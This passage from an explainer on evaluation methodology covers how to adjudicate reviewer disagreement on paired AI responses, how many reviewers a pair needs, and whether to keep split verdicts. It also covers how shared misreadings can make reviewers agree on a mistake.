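Zhao and colleagues' adjudicator reread the reports and the reviewers' reasons, which works well if the text contains the answer to the dispute. If one reviewer cites 8% and 20% in Response A as inconsistent and another calls a tie on consistency, the adjudicator only has to check whether both figures describe the same budget.

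If the reviewers agree on the facts but weigh them differently, the adjudicator adds one more opinion. That opinion decides many of the hardest pairs, so any bias the adjudicator has will be concentrated in those pairs. A second adjudicator could judge a sample of the same disputes to show how much the decisions depend on who adjudicates.

Designers should calculate agreement from the verdicts before adjudication, as the *ShiJianBench* researchers did.

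### How many reviewers are enough?

If each reviewer is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote of three reviewers is right 78.4% of the time, and that of five is right 83.7% of the time. With enough reviewers, the majority would almost always be right.

Reviewers' errors are rarely independent. Suppose one pair in five is misleading, perhaps because the worse response is longer and sounds more confident, and that reviewers are right on 30% of these pairs and 80% of the others. Their average accuracy is still 70%.

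| Reviewers per pair | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, one pair in five misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| A very large number | Nearly 100% | 80.0% |

On the misleading pairs, adding reviewers makes the majority verdict less accurate. It is right 30% of the time with one reviewer, 22% with three and 16% with five. Fixing whatever misleads the reviewers would help more than hiring more of them.

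Reviewers' personal tendencies also carry over from one item to the next. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated how many raters a study needs for reproducible comparisons between models. For one collection of safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis took these tendencies into account. Safety ratings may vary more than judgements of logic, so these numbers don't transfer directly, but the choice of three reviewers per pair is based mainly on cost.

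Zhao and colleagues paid $28 for each judgement, so adding two reviewers to all 1,572 pairs would have cost about $88,000. A designer can get the same majority verdicts for less by asking two more reviewers only about the pairs on which the first three disagree. If the first three are unanimous, two more votes can't change the majority. In Lv and colleagues' study, this method would have avoided more than half of the extra judgements.

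### Resolve disagreement or keep it?

Many projects reduce the reviewers' verdicts on a pair to one label. The case for this is strongest when some of the verdicts are mistakes. If a reviewer calls a pair tied because they overlooked a contradiction, the verdict reflects an error rather than a different perspective on consistency, and keeping it would only add noise. Rankings and tests of judge models are also much simpler with one correct answer per pair.

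The opposing view treats disagreement as information about the responses and the people who read them. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) argue that an argument can have several valid assessments, and that keeping only the majority label leaves out minority views. They reviewed 103 collections of judgements about argument quality and found that only 24 included the individual verdicts. Users of the other 79 cannot tell from the data whether a label was unanimous or chosen by a narrow majority. But they also accept that not all disagreement comes from subjectivity.

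Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on majority labels often strongly favoured one response even when people disagreed about which was better.

Ordinary reward models still treated disputed pairs much like agreed ones, even when every vote was kept. Models that predict a range of scores for each response, instead of one score, were better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

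Whether an adjudicator should resolve a disagreement between reviewers depends largely on whether the rubric gives it a right answer. An adjudicator should resolve a dispute over the fare figures in Response A, because those figures can be checked against the rubric. If reviewers disagree about whether directness matters more than a missing warrant, and the designer hasn't set the weights, there is no right answer, so it is more accurate to record a two-to-one split. The designer should save the original verdicts and reasons in either case, because doing so takes almost no effort and someone may later find that the adjudicator was wrong.

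Removing inconsistent reviewers is a more drastic way to reduce disagreement. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent reviewers from a collection of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The remaining reviewers tended to see more harm. That doesn't show they were right, and the researchers say it is unknown whether such filtering improves models trained on the data.

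### Agreeing on a mistake

If three reviewers overlook the same contradiction in a long report, they will all declare a tie, and their raw agreement will be 100%.

Judge models often agree with each other more than people do. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two judge models gave exactly the same verdict 82.0% of the time, compared with 44.0% for people. This may be because the models are more careful or because they share the same habits. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that a model repeated its own judgements of research papers more consistently than people did, but warns that this consistency is not evidence of greater accuracy.

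A misreading of a criterion is especially hard to detect when it is consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. If each applies their own meaning the same way every time, a retest won't reveal the misreading. Comparing reviewers won't reveal it either if they all share the same wrong meaning.

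Training can make reviewers agree for a bad reason. Suppose a trainer tells reviewers that the response with more figures has better evidence. If Response A contains more percentages than Response B, they would all prefer Response A on evidence, and an adjudicator who attended the same training would confirm their verdict.

To catch a mistake that all the reviewers share, the designer needs a pair of responses with a known answer. The designer could compare Response B with a copy that adds the number of buses, the length of the routes and the year the depot opened. None of these figures bears on whether the buses should be free, so the two versions should tie on evidence. If the reviewers unanimously choose the version with more figures, they are counting irrelevant figures as evidence.
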